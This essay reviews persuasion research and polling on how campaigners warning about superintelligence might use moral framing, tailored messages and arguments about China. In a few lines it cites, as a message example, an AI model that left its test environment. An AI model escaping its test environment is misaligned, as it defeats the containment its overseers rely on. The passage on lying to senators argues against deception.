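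"Moral language" can mean appealing to a value the audience already holds, judging an action or policy to be wrong, or condemning people. A speaker at a church might say that parents have a duty to protect their children, including from superintelligence, that building superintelligence is wrong, or that the people building it are evil. A listener can accept the duty and still think that a careful company is the best protection, or think the work is wrong without disliking the people who do it. Researchers have mostly studied appeals to an audience's values. They have studied moral judgments of a policy less, and condemnation of people hardly at all.

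### Arguing from the audience's values

Researchers usually choose the values for moral reframing using moral foundations theory, which sorts moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty to one's group, respect for authority, and purity (keeping bodies and sacred things free from contamination). In surveys, liberals put more weight on care and fairness than conservatives do, and less on the other three. But *Susceptibility to Moral Arguments Among Liberals and Conservatives* notes that conservatives endorse all five about equally, so a warning about harm to children also appeals to a value they hold.

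Feinberg and Willer (2013), in *The moral roots of environmental attitudes*, suspected that environmentalists were failing to persuade conservatives because they argued mostly from care. Their assistants rated 51 online videos and 232 newspaper opinion pieces, and care was the most prominent of the five concerns in both. The researchers then randomly assigned 308 Americans to read an article about the destruction of nature and people's duty to protect it, an article about pollution contaminating the environment and the need to purify it, or a history of neckties.

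The article about purity largely eliminated the difference between liberals' and conservatives' environmental attitudes. It also disgusted the more conservative readers much more than the article about harm did, while liberals' disgust did not differ significantly between the two.

The experiment is weaker than its reputation. Feinberg and Willer recruited participants through Craigslist, and the sample averaged 3.06 on a scale from 1 (extremely liberal) to 7 (extremely conservative). In the analysis of disgust, a "more conservative" reader scored about 4.4, barely right of the midpoint. The articles also had different photographs. The purity article showed a person drinking contaminated water, while the harm article showed a barren coral reef. Conservatives might care more about dirty drinking water than about distant reefs for reasons unrelated to purity.

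In *From Gulf to Bridge* (2015), Feinberg and Willer looked at whether people reframe their arguments without being told to. They asked 93 liberals to write a case for same-sex marriage that would persuade conservatives, with a chance of a $50 bonus for those who succeeded. Only 9% used a value that conservatives hold more strongly, while 74% argued from liberal values. An overlapping 34% contradicted a conservative value, for example by telling readers that their religion should play no part in the country's laws. Campaigners who are already worried about AI risk are likely to make the same mistake.

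Feinberg and Willer then tested reframed arguments on several political issues. In one experiment, conservatives became more supportive of same-sex marriage after reading that same-sex couples were "proud and patriotic Americans", according to Stanford News (2015). They concluded from the six studies that reframed arguments were typically more effective than arguments based on the speaker's own values.

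Other results are mixed. In a 2013 study by Kidwell, Farmer and Hardesty, appeals to loyalty, authority and purity made conservatives more likely to recycle, and the effect lasted 14 weeks. This is unusually good evidence because it concerns behavior over months. But in *Susceptibility to Moral Arguments Among Liberals and Conservatives*, which tested one-sentence arguments, liberals moved toward liberal positions whichever side's values the argument used. *Morally Reframed Arguments Can Affect Support for Political Candidates* reports two experiments on the 2016 presidential election. Its conclusion favors reframing, but in the second experiment the predicted pattern was not statistically significant on two of the three measures and was borderline on the third.

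Even when reframing works, the benefit is probably small. In *Moral frames are persuasive and moralize attitudes*, Kodapanakkal, Brandt and colleagues (2022) planned for an effect of 0.18 standard deviations, based on earlier research. With an effect of that size, a randomly chosen reader of the better-matched argument would be more persuaded than a randomly chosen reader of the other argument about 55% of the time.

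*The Effect of Ideological Identification on the Endorsement of Moral Values* cites evidence that morally reframed messages persuade partly because readers think they come from their own side. If so, a liberal campaigner's patriotic argument could become less persuasive once the audience learns who is making it.

Choosing the right value takes some research too. *Moral reframing of messages about mask-wearing during the COVID-19 pandemic* reports that, before writing pro-mask messages, the researchers asked Americans about their values and their reasons for not wearing a mask. People who cared strongly about fairness and harm were already more likely to wear masks. Those who avoided masks often seemed concerned with personal liberty, which the questionnaire on moral foundations didn't measure. A campaigner who took "purity" from a textbook list and applied it to AI could similarly miss what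 a conservative audience cares about.

No published experiment seems to have tested a reframed warning about superintelligence. Geoffrey Miller appealed to something like purity when he called superintelligence a false god, and AE Studio appeals to loyalty in its argument about American sovereignty. We don't know whether either appeal persuades conservatives better than a plain statement of the danger.

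### Moral conviction and compromise

Kodapanakkal and colleagues ran three experiments on Americans' attitudes to technologies that use large amounts of personal data. Everyone read a neutral description. Some people also read moral objections, for example that crime-surveillance software violates freedom or that hiring algorithms are biased and harmful. Others read practical objections that the technology was expensive and inefficient.

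The table gives each message's effect in standard deviations, compared with the neutral description alone. "Moral conviction" is how much people said their view was based on their core beliefs about right and wrong.

| Experiment | Added opposition, moral message | Added opposition, practical message | Moral conviction, moral message | Moral conviction, practical message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surveillance, 2,151 people | 0.44 (harm), 0.42 (liberty) | 0.43 | +0.24 (harm), +0.16 (liberty) | −0.10 |
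| Hiring, 1,590 people | 0.44 | 0.46 | +0.22 | −0.15 |
| Hiring, 1,015 people | 0.78 | 0.67 | +0.55 | −0.20 |

The moral and practical messages persuaded people about equally well. The moral messages raised moral conviction in every experiment, while the practical ones lowered it. The drop in the first experiment was not quite statistically significant. People who read the moral messages about hiring also felt more anger and disgust, which may be why their moral conviction rose.

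In the last experiment, Kodapanakkal and colleagues also measured willingness to compromise. They described two candidates for mayor who both agreed with the participant about hiring algorithms. One would vote against any proposal that fell short of the participant's position, while the other would make concessions in return for gains elsewhere. People who had read the moral message supported the uncompromising candidate about 0.2 standard deviations more than other participants did, but they didn't support the compromising candidate significantly less.

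Participants then played a game for real money. Each had to choose one of six policies, ranging from full use of the algorithm to none, and was told that the other player held the opposite view. They got a deal only if both picked the same policy. Those who had read the moral message offered the other player 0.16 standard deviations less than the control group did. The practical message lowered moral conviction but made no clear difference to how willing people were to compromise.

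These effects are small and were measured minutes after people read a message, but they could still matter to a campaign. Suppose a voter becomes convinced that companies must not build superintelligence, and Congress then considers a bill that requires safety tests but no ban. A voter convinced by practical arguments may see the bill as progress, while one convinced by moral arguments may see it as a license to do something evil. The second reaction is a problem for a campaigner who thinks tests and audits would be enough. A campaigner who thinks only a ban would prevent extinction may welcome supporters who won't accept less.

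Moral conviction has advantages for a campaign as well. Luttrell and Togans (2021) review evidence that people with moralized attitudes are harder to sway with group pressure or counterarguments, which would help if AI companies spent heavily on advertising. Such people may also do more for their cause. In *Genetically Engineered Foods and Moral Absolutism*, a representative German survey, opponents of genetically engineered food held more absolute moral views than supporters and were more willing to donate five euros to their side. The survey can't show that their convictions caused the donations, though, and opponents also had more trust that the groups they gave to would be effective.

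Whether a moral or a practical argument works better may depend on how the listener already thinks about AI. *Challenging Moral Attitudes With Moral Messages* reports two studies of messages that argued against people's existing views. Moral arguments worked better than practical ones on people whose views rested on moral concerns, and worse on people whose views didn't. An engineer who believes that delaying AI would delay cures and lead to deaths might therefore respond best to a moral argument. A small-business owner who sees AI as a way to save on bookkeeping might respond better to a practical one, such as the lack of a dependable way to shut the system down.

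### People who already object to AI on moral grounds

Some Americans already treat AI as a moral issue, but mostly because of uses that have little to do with extinction. In *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, Victoria Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues first measured moral language in American news headlines from 2018 to 2024. They found about as much of it in headlines on AI as in those on vaccines and genetically modified food. A co-author's summary, in Marginal Revolution's *The moralization of artificial intelligence* (2026), adds that the sharpest rise came within weeks of ChatGPT's release in late 2022.

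They then asked representative samples of Americans about uses of AI, including art, legal work and romantic companionship. Depending on the use, between 6% and 44% opposed it outright. Most opponents said they would still object if the technology proved beneficial, which the researchers call consequence insensitivity. People who moralized one use also tended to moralize the others, so a single underlying attitude explained the answers better than separate worries about each use.

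The team invited some participants back 75 or 573 days later for a task in which using AI would help them. Each additional standard deviation in a participant's earlier moralization score was associated with 42% less AI use. Because these participants gave up useful help, their survey answers are harder to dismiss as just talk. But the study didn't randomly assign people to moralize AI, so their reluctance could also reflect a general dislike of new technology or little practice with it.

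The co-author goes further in a summary, saying that someone who gives one weak reason after another for opposing AI is probably feeling instead of thinking. That conclusion is too strong, because a person who thinks a machine can't love anyone has a reason to object to AI companions that no evidence about users' happiness would answer. In his introduction to Oldemburgo de Mello's *AI's Fiercest Critics Are Opting Out of the Conversations That Matters Most* (2026), Michael Inzlicht, who supervised the research, calls AI "normal technology" despite the hype and doom. Oldemburgo de Mello is more open to the critics. According to Inzlicht's introduction to her follow-up essay, *Some Things Are Not Negotiable. Is AI One of Them?* (2026), she accepts that an absolute moral objection to AI could be reasonable, and then asks whether it is.

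People with absolute objections to AI disagree with campaigners who warn of extinction about what would settle the matter, though the two groups may look like natural allies. A warning of extinction is a claim about consequences, and most people who give it would relax if someone proved that superintelligence was safe. The October 2025 statement, for example, asked only for a conditional ban. Someone who would reject AI however safe it was might sign that statement and then feel betrayed when the ban ended. People with absolute objections are also a minority, so a message written for them may not suit most voters.

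### Miller's speech and Sotala's objection

Miller's speech to national conservatives in September 2025 combined all these uses of moral language. He appealed to his audience's values, called superintelligence evil, and condemned people, often identifying them by their politics.

In *My talk on AI risks at the National Conservatism conference last week* (2025), Miller described most American AI developers as "liberal Bay Area atheists" who view traditional religion with contempt. He included rationalists, the online community where much of the early work on AI risk took place, among the people who treat superintelligence as a savior. He urged listeners to regard the developers of superintelligence as "betrayers of our species, traitors to our nation", and ended by warning that the industry's lobbyists wanted the administration to let "our political enemies" summon demons. Yet he introduced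 the text by saying that AI should be a human issue, not a partisan one.

Kaj Sotala, who also writes about AI risk, replied that he had expected to support the speech because he wanted conservatives as allies. But he thought it demonized everyone associated with AI, including many people who work on safety. A conservative convinced by Miller would have reason to ignore rationalists, some of whom know the most about the technical problem. Sotala also worried that liberals who heard of the speech might decide that AI was their side's project and defend it, or notice Miller's account of how AI could be used against conservatives and like the idea.

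Sotala also questioned the speech's accuracy. Miller had said that the big AI companies want people to have their most intimate relationships with AI. Sotala thought this was fair to xAI, which sells AI companions, but pointed out that other companies train their models to refuse sexual role-play. When another reader mentioned Meta, he accepted that the description might fit two companies. He suggested telling conservatives that even liberals were alarmed by chatbots' effect on relationships. This would keep the appeal to marriage and use liberals' alarm as evidence for the warning.

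In reply, Miller repeated his case for stigma and added that technical safety work often serves to make AI companies look responsible. He said he wanted arguments that appealed about equally to people with different values, and did not want to make AI a conservative or liberal cause.

This is a good defense of choosing values to suit the audience, but Sotala had already said he approved of that. He objected to blaming liberals, which Miller could have left out without weakening his argument about marriage or jobs. Miller's better evidence is the reception he reported, which included good questions, many useful conversations and interest from conservative media. But those responses came from conservatives, so they can't show how liberals would react.

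Later polls don't settle the question either. Liberals have become much more worried about extinction from AI since 2023, the opposite of what Sotala feared. But few of them can have heard Miller's speech, and many had heard Trump praise AI. Sotala's fear could still come true if a prominent Republican gave the same speech on national television.

### Whether to treat AI company leaders as enemies

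Sotala objected mainly to blaming liberals. Other people who worry about AI object to making enemies of the industry's leaders, whatever their politics. They argue that two sides in a conflict may still look for a deal that suits both, whereas enemies expect to gain only from each other's defeat. On this view, repeatedly saying in public that two groups want to destroy each other makes them more likely to try, even if the speaker believes it. When the groups are governments and companies with powerful AI, that could itself lead to catastrophe.

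Their main example was a post on X by Eliezer Yudkowsky during the Trump administration's dispute with Anthropic. By their account, Yudkowsky warned Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, that AI company leaders would discard him once they no longer needed him. A reader who defended the post thought it was a fair warning to politicians in general about a conflict they hadn't noticed.

That defense is part of a broader reply that enmity can be one-sided, and that a group that doesn't realize it has an enemy is worse off for being polite. Some defenders of harsh language compare building superintelligence to attempted murder, which nobody tries to stop by looking for a compromise. Like Miller, they think politeness makes the warning sound insincere. Others worry about honesty, because someone who avoids mentioning a real feud between two chief executives for fear of making it worse gives the audience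 a less accurate picture.

A more moderate position is to condemn people's actions without labeling the people themselves. A researcher who hears "your work could kill everyone" can respond by leaving, but one who hears "you are a murderer" may stop listening or decide that there is no point in trying to be good. Friends who might have talked the researcher into quitting may also conclude that it's hopeless. Someone in the debate suggested that "manslaughter" would be more accurate than "murder", because researchers are accused of recklessness, not of wanting to kill.

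Timing may matter too. One of Miller's critics argued that calling people evil works only after most of the public agrees. Until then, it forces onlookers to decide whether the accused or the accuser is the villain, and both lose standing. This is especially damaging for campaigners who warn of extinction, because their credibility depends heavily on the AI scientists and executives who have endorsed the warning. The critic advised them to at least blame chief executives rather than ordinary researchers.

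Miller replied that most people already worry about AI but don't know they are the majority. If so, publicizing the polls would make stigma more effective. But the polls he had in mind measure worry about a technology, and someone can want AI companies to slow down without thinking their employees deserve to lose their friends. Campaigners would need to ask separately whether people support stigmatizing employees.

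Both sides of this dispute argue from analogy and guesswork, and they have different listeners in mind. Harsh language could bring more people to a protest but make researchers at AI companies less willing to talk. Its value would then depend on which group had more influence over what the companies did.

### How often messages really backfire

People who warn about moral language often use "backfire" loosely. If a conservative hears Sanders call superintelligence immoral and is unmoved, the message has failed to persuade but hasn't backfired. It would have backfired if it had turned that conservative from supporting safety tests to opposing them.

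Researchers once thought this kind of backfire was common. In a 2010 study, conservatives who read a correction saying that Iraq had not had weapons of mass destruction became more convinced that it had. The political scientists Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter then looked for the same effect on 52 issues, in five experiments with more than 10,100 people. They reported in 2019 that no correction reliably caused it, even on the most partisan subjects. People generally moved toward the facts, including facts that embarrassed their own side.

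Wood and Porter tested factual corrections, not moral condemnation. Their results are reassuring for a campaigner who wants to tell Republicans about an AI model that left its test environment, but less so for one who wants to call AI developers traitors. People can accept a fact from an opponent without losing face, but it is much harder for them to accept that their own friends are evil.

A more common problem is a message that gains support on one side and loses some on the other. English and Kalla's combined argument about race and class did this, and it backfired among Republicans by lowering their support. Moral reframing seems less likely to cause such losses, at least among liberals. They were open to arguments from conservative values in the study of one-sentence messages, so a patriotic case for AI safety needn't offend them, though one that names them as the enemy might.

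### Where the risk is greatest

Moral language is probably riskiest when it condemns a group the listener belongs to. Täuber and colleagues have linked moralized messages to defensive reactions. A liberal who hears that liberals are building a false god has more to defend than one who hears only that superintelligence is dangerous. Telling an audience that everyone who uses chatbots is complicit carries the same risk, because it would condemn much of the audience. No published study seems to have tested such a message about AI.

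Moral language also invites listeners to check the speaker's own conduct. In climate research published in 2016, Attari, Krantz and Weber found that people thought a scientist less credible, and were less inclined to follow the scientist's advice on saving energy, if the scientist used a lot of energy at home. A chief executive who calls superintelligence a threat to humanity while trying to build it would have a similar problem, as would a campaigner who denounces AI companies but takes their money. Engagious didn't test this, because it didn't ask its focus groups to compare an executive's warning with the same warning from a speaker who had quit.

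Appealing to values the audience does not share seems less dangerous than accidentally contradicting the values it does hold. In the experiments on reframing, arguments from the wrong values mostly failed to persuade, but they did not drive anyone away. A third of the liberals accidentally contradicted their audience's values when they wrote about same-sex marriage. A secular speaker who tells a religious audience that faith has no place in AI policy would make the same mistake, and would lose the help of churches that already had their own reasons to object to a machine with godlike powers.

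## One message for everyone or a different one for each side?

A campaigner could warn Democrats about lost jobs and Republicans about terrorists who use AI to make weapons. Tailoring messages like this is worthwhile only if the best message for each side beats the best single message by enough to justify the extra cost.

The effects in this table are invented. They show how many percentage points each message adds to support for compulsory safety tests in an audience that is half Democratic and half Republican.

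| Message | Democrats | Republicans | Whole audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost jobs | +5 | +1 | +3 |
| Terrorists using AI | +1 | +4 | +2.5 |
| An AI model that left its test environment | +4 | +3 | +3.5 |
| Jobs for Democrats, terrorists for Republicans | +5 | +4 | +4.5 |

Tailoring gains one point more than telling everyone about the AI model. That gain has to justify the expense of a second set of advertisements and research into which message suits whom. It would disappear if one person in five learned that the campaign was telling the other side something different and those people's support ended up five points lower as a result. A campaigner who guessed wrong and sent each side the other's message would gain only one point in total.

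### Do the parties respond to different arguments?

Democrats and Republicans who read the same argument usually move in the same direction and by similar amounts, according to *Persuasion in Parallel* (Coppock 2021), a book draft that brings together many randomized experiments. An op-ed or video typically shifts opinion by about five percentage points, and a third to a half of that shift remains ten days later. If people respond to AI warnings in the same way, the two party columns in a real version of the table would be nearly identical, so the same message would be best for both sides and tailoring it would gain almost nothing.

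Effects described as "similar" can still differ in size. In one of the experiments, people read an op-ed by Rand Paul, a Republican senator, in favor of a flat income tax. On a seven-point scale, it moved Republicans 1.13 points toward Paul's position and Democrats 0.54, a difference that chance would rarely produce. Coppock considers such differences politically unimportant. John Sides, one of five political scientists who debated the finished book in Coppock, Mutz and colleagues (2023), *Conversation Among Critics*, was less sure, and asked what it would mean if one party moved two or three times as far as the other. A gap that large might make tailored messages worth testing for a campaigner.

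The op-ed also identified Paul as a Republican, which may be why Republicans liked it more. Coppock's argument doesn't cover party cues, and another of the critics, Eunji Kim, pointed out that most political messages now contain them. Since Trump's hoax posts, many Republicans will read a party cue into any warning about superintelligence. The experiments suggest that the same argument can work for both parties, but they don't show that the same person can deliver it to both.

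Some evidence on AI points the same way. *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, a survey in seven countries, found that political ideology did not predict support for regulating AI. That result combines all seven countries, so it could hide a division among Americans. In the American dial tests, Engagious (2026) found an order of topics that worked with both liberals and conservatives.

### Tests of tailored messages

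The most favorable evidence for tailoring comes from a 2023 study by Ben Tappin, Chloe Wittenberg and colleagues, which MIT News describes in *Study*. More than 23,000 Americans took part in the first stage. Some watched one of many video ads about an immigration bill or universal basic income, while a control group read only basic facts about the policy. The researchers used the results to train a model that predicted which ad would work best on which kind of person.

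They then showed another 5,000 people either the best ad overall, an ad picked at random, or an ad the model had matched to one to four of their characteristics. Matching on a single characteristic, such as party, could make the ads 70% more effective than showing everyone the best ad. If the best ad raised support by three points, matched ads would raise it by about five. Matching on more characteristics, such as age and moral values, added nothing. The advantage of matching varied a good deal between the two policies and was smaller in a second experiment about a less common type of campaign.

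Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found no clear benefit from customizing arguments to the reader. They had GPT-4, an AI model released in 2023, argue against the views of about 3,700 Americans on immigration or on teachers' politics in the classroom. Some people read a generic argument, and others read one built around their own traits and beliefs. The messages moved opinion by about 2.5 to 4 points on average, and the customized ones did little better than the generic ones.

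This conflicts with the earlier study less than it seems to. Argyle and colleagues could reliably detect only an advantage of about two points or more. If a generic message moved people by 2.5 points, a customized one that was 70% better would move them by 4.25, and the experiment might have missed that 1.75-point difference. But *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* also found that GPT-4's tailored messages did no better than its best untailored ones.

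The two kinds of study also tailored messages differently. Tappin and Wittenberg's team used data on which ads had persuaded similar people, whereas GPT-4 had only a description of each person to work from. Newer AI models may do better. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* reached a contrary result, estimating that matching ads to people's personalities would persuade about 2,500 more people in every 100,000. However, its participants rated how persuasive the ads seemed, and such ratings are a poor guide to how much ads change minds.

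### Guessing what will work

Campaigners who tailor messages by intuition also have to guess which ones will work. David Broockman, Joshua Kalla and colleagues (2024) measured the effects of 172 messages on 21 political issues, then asked 1,524 people who worked in politics to predict those effects. The professionals did barely better than chance, and those with more experience weren't noticeably more accurate. Stafford's *Our intuitions about political advertising are poor* links such mistakes to a wider temptation to believe that personalized messages are especially powerful.

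Experts did a little better in *Politicizing mask-wearing*, in which 1,034 academics, practitioners and members of the public predicted how well seven messages about wearing masks would work on each party's supporters. The academics and practitioners were more accurate than the public, and the predictions were somewhat related to the results. But every group overestimated the messages' effects, especially on Democrats, who hardly responded to them. A campaigner could therefore rank the messages fairly well and still pay for a Democratic version that had almost no effect.

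General theories of persuasion don't help much either. In *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (2024), Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues analyzed tests of 617 ads by Democratic and other left-leaning groups, with more than 500,000 respondents. Ads were often 50% more or less persuasive than average, but features such as a negative tone, new facts or an appeal to anger explained little of the difference. Features that seemed to help in 2018 did not help in 2020. Hewitt and colleagues calculated that a campaign might do best to spend over 10% of its media budget on experiments.

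A simple survey experiment would need about 39,000 Republicans per message to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a four-point effect from a three-point one. Few AI safety groups could afford experiments that large for each party. Measuring opinions both before and after the message would reduce the number of people needed, but finding a better message for everyone will usually be cheaper than finding the best one for each side.

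Much of the advice on talking to conservatives about AI comes from meetings. AE Studio learned which arguments impressed congressional staff, Soares drew lessons from a dinner, and Miller reported a warm reception from national conservatives. The finding about professional predictions casts doubt on whether any of them can tell which message would persuade Republican voters. Listeners in a meeting may nod out of politeness, and nobody knows how they would have responded to a different argument.

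Meetings give better evidence about the people who attend them. A lobbyist who wants one senator's vote can ask what worries the senator, answer the objections and later see how the senator votes. But policy professionals may be harder to persuade than other people. In a version of the flat-tax experiment with 518 of them, some of whom read no op-ed, Paul's article shifted Republicans by 0.52 points and Democrats by 0.29, about half as much as in the other sample.

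### When the other side is listening

A message written for one side usually reaches the other side too. Miller gave his speech to a conservative audience and then posted the text online, where Sotala read its attack on liberals and objected. A liberal who had heard Miller talk about inequality might feel that the speech revealed what he really thought of liberals.

A message may still persuade people who know it is tailored to them. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (Carrella, Simchon and colleagues, 2025) reports three studies in which pop-ups warned people about political ads matched to their personalities. The matched ads kept an advantage despite the warnings. But a warning that an ad suits your personality is much milder than a recording of the same speaker promising Republicans an American victory in AI and telling Democrats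 that nobody should build superintelligence. No published experiment on AI seems to have measured how much trust a speaker loses when listeners discover such a contradiction.

Campaigners can reduce the danger of seeming inconsistent by having each audience hear from people who already share its values. A conservative parent and a union organizer can give different reasons for the same safety test without either of them changing their argument to suit the audience. They still need to agree on what to ask for. If one calls for a worldwide ban and the other for faster American development, a journalist who notices will reasonably ask what the campaign wants.

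### What comes with a warning about China

Messages about rivalry with China may interest conservatives, but they could also build support for faster AI development. In Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats said it was extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in developing AI. More Americans thought China was ahead (36%) than thought the United States was (12%), and people who believe their country is losing a race are likely to want it to speed up.

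Opponents of regulation already use the argument this way. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes Senator Ted Cruz saying that the way to beat China is to "outrace them in innovation" instead of burdening developers with European-style rules. The paper calls the result a "Regulation Sacrifice".

Fear of powerful AI can also intensify the race to build it. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recounts how, after ChatGPT's release, Biden administration officials grew worried that AGI would arrive soon and suddenly, and give whoever built it first a lasting advantage. Combined with the rivalry with China, these beliefs led to a strategy of building AGI first and restricting China's supply of chips. People who warn about superintelligence also expect it to arrive soon and suddenly, so a warning that mentions China may leave an official more eager to win than to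 slow down.

Experiments on this are scarce. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, part of a 2019 report, describes a survey in which all respondents read that an AI arms race with China was beginning. Some then read an article arguing that the United States should invest heavily to stay ahead, which hardly changed their views. Others read an article that quoted Elon Musk and warned that the race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war. According to GovAI, this warning lowered support for more U.S. investment in military AI by 27%. A similar article that quoted Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of humanity had little effect.

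The article about staying ahead may have done little because even the control group had just read about the race, so the survey can't show what happens when a speaker brings up China for the first time. America's New Majority Project, a conservative group, came closer to testing this. It polled Americans on whether they preferred to limit AI development or speed it up, then asked again after they had considered the threat of China taking the lead. Support for limits fell from 66% to 50%, and support for speeding up rose from 19% to 33%.

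The lead for limits shrank from 47 points to 17. The poll had no control group, so some of that change could come from people guessing what the pollster wanted to hear. But the group behind the poll presents the result as evidence that citing the threat from China can weaken support for restrictions, which should worry campaigners who planned to use that threat to win restrictions.

Most voters still choose safety when a pollster makes them choose. The table adds figures from Vigers and Lall's Gallup report, *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*; Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*; and an AI Policy Institute poll in TIME's *Voters Value Safe AI Growth Over China Competition*.

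| Source | Choice | Safety | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| TIME, June 2024 | Use America's lead to enforce safety limits on every country, or outpace China | 50% | 23% |
| Vigers and Lall | Keep safety rules, or develop AI as quickly as possible (no mention of China) | 80% | 9% |
| Fox News, December 2025 | Develop AI carefully, or rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China | 8 in 10 | 2 in 10 |
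| America's New Majority Project, first answer | Limit rapid development, or allow it | 66% | 19% |
| America's New Majority Project, after considering China | Limit development, or speed it up | 50% | 33% |

Few people tell pollsters they oppose caution, so support in some of these majorities is less firm than it looks. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) describes a harder test, in which the polling firm Change Research asked 2,702 registered voters in April 2026 about stricter rules that might let China take the lead. A majority still preferred the rules, and more Republicans wanted regulation than opposed it.

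In CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), most Americans said the country must develop AI faster than China, but they also wanted development to slow down. Emphasizing China appeals to the first wish, and emphasizing control appeals to the second. Control seems to matter to more people. About eight in ten adults in the AP-NORC poll called it a high priority, but the Los Angeles Times reports that slightly under half said the same about competing with China.

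Whether the China argument helps depends largely on what the speaker is asking for. It suits a campaign for better security at AI companies or tighter export controls. In the poll that TIME reported, 73% of Republicans and 59% of Democrats wanted to ban exports of powerful AI models to potential adversaries such as China. The argument suits a campaign for an international halt much less well, because stressing Chinese treachery makes a treaty harder to sell. In the New Majority poll, 82% of Republicans did not trust the Chinese Communist Party to keep an agreement to limit AI.

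A national security message can focus on terrorism instead of rivalry with China. Trippenbach and colleagues found that messages about weapons of mass destruction did relatively well with Trump voters, and a warning about terrorists gives nobody a reason to build superintelligence sooner. But such a warning could lead to different rules from the ones a campaigner wants. For example, officials might stop an AI model from explaining how to make a virus without limiting how capable the next model could be.

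### Choosing among true reasons

A speaker who worries about both jobs and terrorism can emphasize one to Democrats and the other to Republicans without saying anything false. The best defense of this is that nobody can give every reason in a short talk, and listeners have little use for a reason based on values they reject. A doctor might warn a singer that smoking damages the voice and tell a student how expensive it is, and neither would have grounds to complain. Arguing from conservative values, as AE Studio advocates, is honest in the same way if the speaker believes the arguments.

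The best objection to tailoring the message is that listeners use a speaker's reasons to work out what the speaker wants. Suppose a campaigner who mainly fears extinction tells a union that AI will take its members' jobs, then asks it to support a ban on superintelligence. A member might expect the campaigner to accept generous retraining instead of a ban, which the campaigner would never do. The campaigner has misled the union about the campaign's purpose, even though every sentence was true. One remedy is to mention the main fear, even briefly, and say what would address it, while still spending most of the talk on jobs.

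Saying what one doesn't believe is a different matter, although there is a serious argument for it. Most people would lie to save a life, for example by misleading a murderer about where a victim is hiding. If superintelligence would kill everyone, and a senator would vote for limits only after hearing something false, anyone who would lie to the murderer has to explain why they wouldn't lie to the senator.

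One reason not to lie is that the campaigner can't be nearly as sure the lie will work, because professionals are bad at predicting what persuades people. The warning also depends on trust, and one exposed lie would give AI companies an excuse to dismiss everything else the campaigner says. And people who sincerely believe that slowing AI would delay cures and lead to millions of deaths could justify lying in the same way, which would leave voters with no reason to believe either side.

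The rivalry with China illustrates how far a speaker can honestly tailor a message. Someone who thinks no country should build superintelligence can honestly warn that Chinese spies might steal a dangerous American model, but can't honestly say that America must build superintelligence first, even if the audience would welcome that message.
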